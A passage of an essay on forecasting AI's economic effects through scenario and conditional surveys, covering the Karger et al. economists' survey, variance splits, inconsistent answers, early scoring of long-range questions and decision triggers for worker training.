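In one question, the researchers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked each expert what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first release of the report, in November 2025, presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would be the best match.

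The share of panellists expected to choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that the scenario wins. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the rest will choose "moderate", so she sees no chance that "rapid" will win. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", both would answer 23%. Readers noticed the error within weeks, and the institute changed its wording to describe a share of panellists.

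Letting a panel resolve the question made sense because no official statistic measures the general level of AI progress. The same problem will arise with end states, since somebody has to judge whether freight has settled on remote supervision or is only using it temporarily. It is safer to ask for the probability that more than half of a named panel will choose a given description on a given date.

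### Economists' forecasts under three scenarios

The third project is the survey by Karger and colleagues, published as a working paper in 2026. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Completing the survey took about eight hours on average.

Each scenario described what AI could do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI helps people, for example by writing a decent literature review, and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. Under rapid progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. The respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast the economy both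 under each one and overall.

| Economists' answers | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Labour's share of output, 2050 | 50% | 52% | 50% | 45% |

The last three rows give medians. Even under rapid progress, the economists expected growth of only 3.3%, which is high for a rich country today but was ordinary in the 1950s and 1960s. They were much less sure about that scenario than about the others. The other groups mostly agreed on the direction of each change, and AI professionals expected the largest effect, with growth reaching 5.3% a year by the late 2040s.

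These answers are enough to compute a mixture forecast. Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.47%, close to the economists' overall forecast of 2.5%. The same calculation for work hours gives 12.6%, well above their overall figure of 10.1%. This gap can arise even if everyone answered consistently, because a weighted average of group medians need not equal the overall median, especially when a few people expect very high values. It suggests that a planner who needs an average should not rely on the overall median.

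### What the measured split measures

Karger and colleagues split the total variance of the forecasts in two ways at once: between and within scenarios, and between and within forecasters. The table gives the results for economists as percentages of the total.

| | Between scenarios | Within scenarios, each forecaster's own uncertainty | Within scenarios, disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
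| Economic growth, 2030 | 5% | 79% | 16% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 5% | 75% | 19% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 3% | 85% | 12% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 4% | 57% | 40% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 2% | 79% | 19% |

They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Scenarios still matter, though.

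The researchers had the full range of each forecast only for the overall and rapid cases, so they treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario. Based on the medians in the previous table, differences between scenarios account for about 5% of the variance in growth with two scenarios, which matches the published figure, and 8 to 9% with all three kept separate. Weighting the three equally would raise the share to only about 10%, so the result still holds for growth.

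The uncertainty between scenarios and the uncertainty within them don't correspond to path and timing uncertainty. "Assisting technology" in the slow scenario sounds like an end state, but the researchers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that laws, habits or technical problems might delay its use. Slow, moderate and rapid progress are three speeds in the same direction, so the uncertainty between scenarios is closer to timing uncertainty.

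Within each scenario, path uncertainty is mixed with uncertainty about recessions, immigration and everything else that affects an economy. Two economists could both assume rapid progress, but one might expect AI to assist workers while the other expects it to replace them. The split counts this as disagreement within a scenario. Such disagreement is largest for the labour force in 2050, at 40%. The choice between assisting workers and replacing them plausibly explains part of it, but the survey can't show how much.

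In 2009, Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton published the best-known breakdown of uncertainty in climate projections. For global temperature, the greenhouse gas emissions scenario contributes little uncertainty in the first decades but becomes the largest source by the end of the century.

The economists' forecasts don't show this pattern. The share of variance between scenarios stays at 5% for growth and falls from 6% in 2030 to 2% in 2050 for the wealth of the richest tenth. This is probably because an emissions scenario covers the whole century, whereas the AI scenarios stop at 2030. An economist who assumes slow progress until then may still expect very capable AI by 2040, so the assumption does little to constrain her forecast for 2050. End states last by definition, so a survey that used them as scenarios should behave more like the climate projections, with the scenario accounting for more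 of the variance in later years.

The choice of outcome to forecast also matters. Economic growth depends on so many things that few scenarios would account for much of its variance. The number of truck drivers or customer-service staff would be a better test, because it differs so much between the end states.

### Whether a condition is a cause

A conditional forecast describes a world in which something has happened, and that world may differ from ours in other ways too. McCaslin and colleagues included events in their trees that were not causes of the outcome. Their experts thought extinction nearly twice as likely if AI had cut many people off from money, votes or housing by 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study online, a reader objected that such a warning might reduce the risk by frightening governments into action. The institute replied that the sample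 was very small and that this kind of warning might not provoke much of a reaction. In another of its studies, experts worried about AI said they would lower their estimate of the risk if AI killed large numbers of people in escalating incidents, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

A numerical example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose half of American states have strong drivers' unions, and a tax on driverless trucks raises the chance that drivers stay in the cab by 10 percentage points in every state.

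| | Chance that the state passes the tax | Chance that drivers stay, without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong unions | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Weak unions | 10% | 30% | 40% |

Drivers stay in about 76% of states that pass the tax and about 37% of those that don't. An accurate conditional forecaster would report a gap of 38 percentage points. Most of that gap comes from the unions, so an official who took it for the effect of the tax would overestimate that effect nearly fourfold.

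The economists expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid progress, a difference of roughly 10 million workers. Karger and colleagues attribute this difference to AI, but they warn that it is not a clean causal estimate, since worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ in other ways.

The researchers asked respondents to estimate the effect of each of six policies in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. The economists estimated that paying for displaced workers to retrain would add half a percentage point to labour force participation in 2030. This is the right question for someone choosing a policy. Someone who only wants to know what is coming can use the ordinary conditional forecast, because a signpost needs to be good evidence of an outcome but doesn't need to cause it.

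### Answers that don't add up

People often give conditional probabilities that are inconsistent with their overall estimates. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and puts the risk of disaster at 10% if it happens, her overall estimate of the risk must be at least 2%, so she can't consistently put it at 1%. McCaslin and colleagues programmed their survey to catch such answers and ask for a correction.

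Whole ranges are harder to keep consistent than single probabilities. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects growth of around 8% if it happens can't also say that growth has only a 10% chance overall of exceeding 4%. Depending on the question and the year, between 11% and 21% of the distributions that Karger and colleagues fitted to the economists' answers were inconsistent in this way, and they left these out of the split. Some of the inconsistency may come from the fitted curves rather than the economists' answers. Leaving these answers out could also bias the split, because the economists who gave them may have held different views from the rest.

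It helps to show forecasters what their answers imply. In a follow-up to the conditional trees, seven superforecasters gave a probability for each of the 16 combinations of four events, and the risk of extinction in each. Their spreadsheet showed the overall risk these numbers implied. Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates since the first survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers can't tell whether the exercise or several months of AI news changed their minds. Either way, the first answers were not very firm, and the value of a question depends directly on such estimates.

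A survey on end states would be easier, because its probabilities would be closer to 50% than to 0.1%. It would still need this kind of check, especially for the path weights.

### Scoring forecasts for 2040

Forecasts for 2040 or 2100 can't be checked yet, but long-range forecasts made decades ago can be. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues went back in 2022 and 2023 to score predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists had done better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can therefore help over decades on some subjects, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones.

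Some long-range forecasting questions can resolve early. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The question resolves as soon as that happens. If it resolves "yes", a 60% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.32, where lower is better. The quarter of experts who gave more than 81% would score below 0.08, and the quarter who gave less than 30% would score above 0.98.

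Early scores of this kind favour people who expect fast progress, because a question with a 2040 deadline can resolve as "yes" in any year but as "no" only at the end. Ranking the panel's members on such questions would be unfair until the slower ones have had time to resolve.

Forecasters can also learn from changes in their own answers. In 2026 the panel's organisers repeated a question for the first time, asking again about AI's effect on society by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 2026). McCaslin and colleagues propose a stricter test. When their 2030 questions resolve, they want to check whether forecasters change their estimates as much as they said they would. A forecaster who said she would triple her estimate after an event and then barely moves it has given a poor conditional forecast, even though nobody yet knows the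 final outcome.

### From signposts to triggers

A signpost helps a planner only if observing it could change what she does. In a RAND review published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommended conditional forecasts and triggers for reassessment, which are events that decision-makers agree in advance will make them revisit a plan. A trigger needs a threshold, a date and a named decision.

The truck questions above show how to choose one. Suppose a driving course costs a state $10,000 per trainee and is worth $30,000 to the trainee, but only if drivers stay in the cab. The course pays for itself if the weight on human plus assistant is above a third. At 50%, the state should keep training drivers. If a manufacturer lets its trucks run with no one in the cab for a year, the weight falls to 20% and the state should stop. If no manufacturer does, the weight rises to 70%.

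Enrolling everyone now gives an expected gain of $5,000 per trainee. If the state knew the answer first, it would gain $11,000 in the 60% of cases where the answer is "no" and nothing otherwise, an average of $6,600. The answer is therefore worth $1,600 per trainee. The question about Level 2 trucks is worth nothing to the state, because the state would run the course whether the weight was 48% or 58%.

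A trigger has to come early enough for people to act on it. A driving course is short, so the state can wait for good evidence and still adjust. Training a radiologist takes about ten years, including medical school, so hospitals need much earlier, less certain triggers, such as a national screening programme allowing software to report alone.

The wording also has to rule out false alarms. If the trigger had been a single truck on a public highway with nobody inside, Starsky would have met it in June 2019, nine months before the company closed. Aurora would have met it again in 2025, but it put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks. The sample question therefore requires twelve months in a row.
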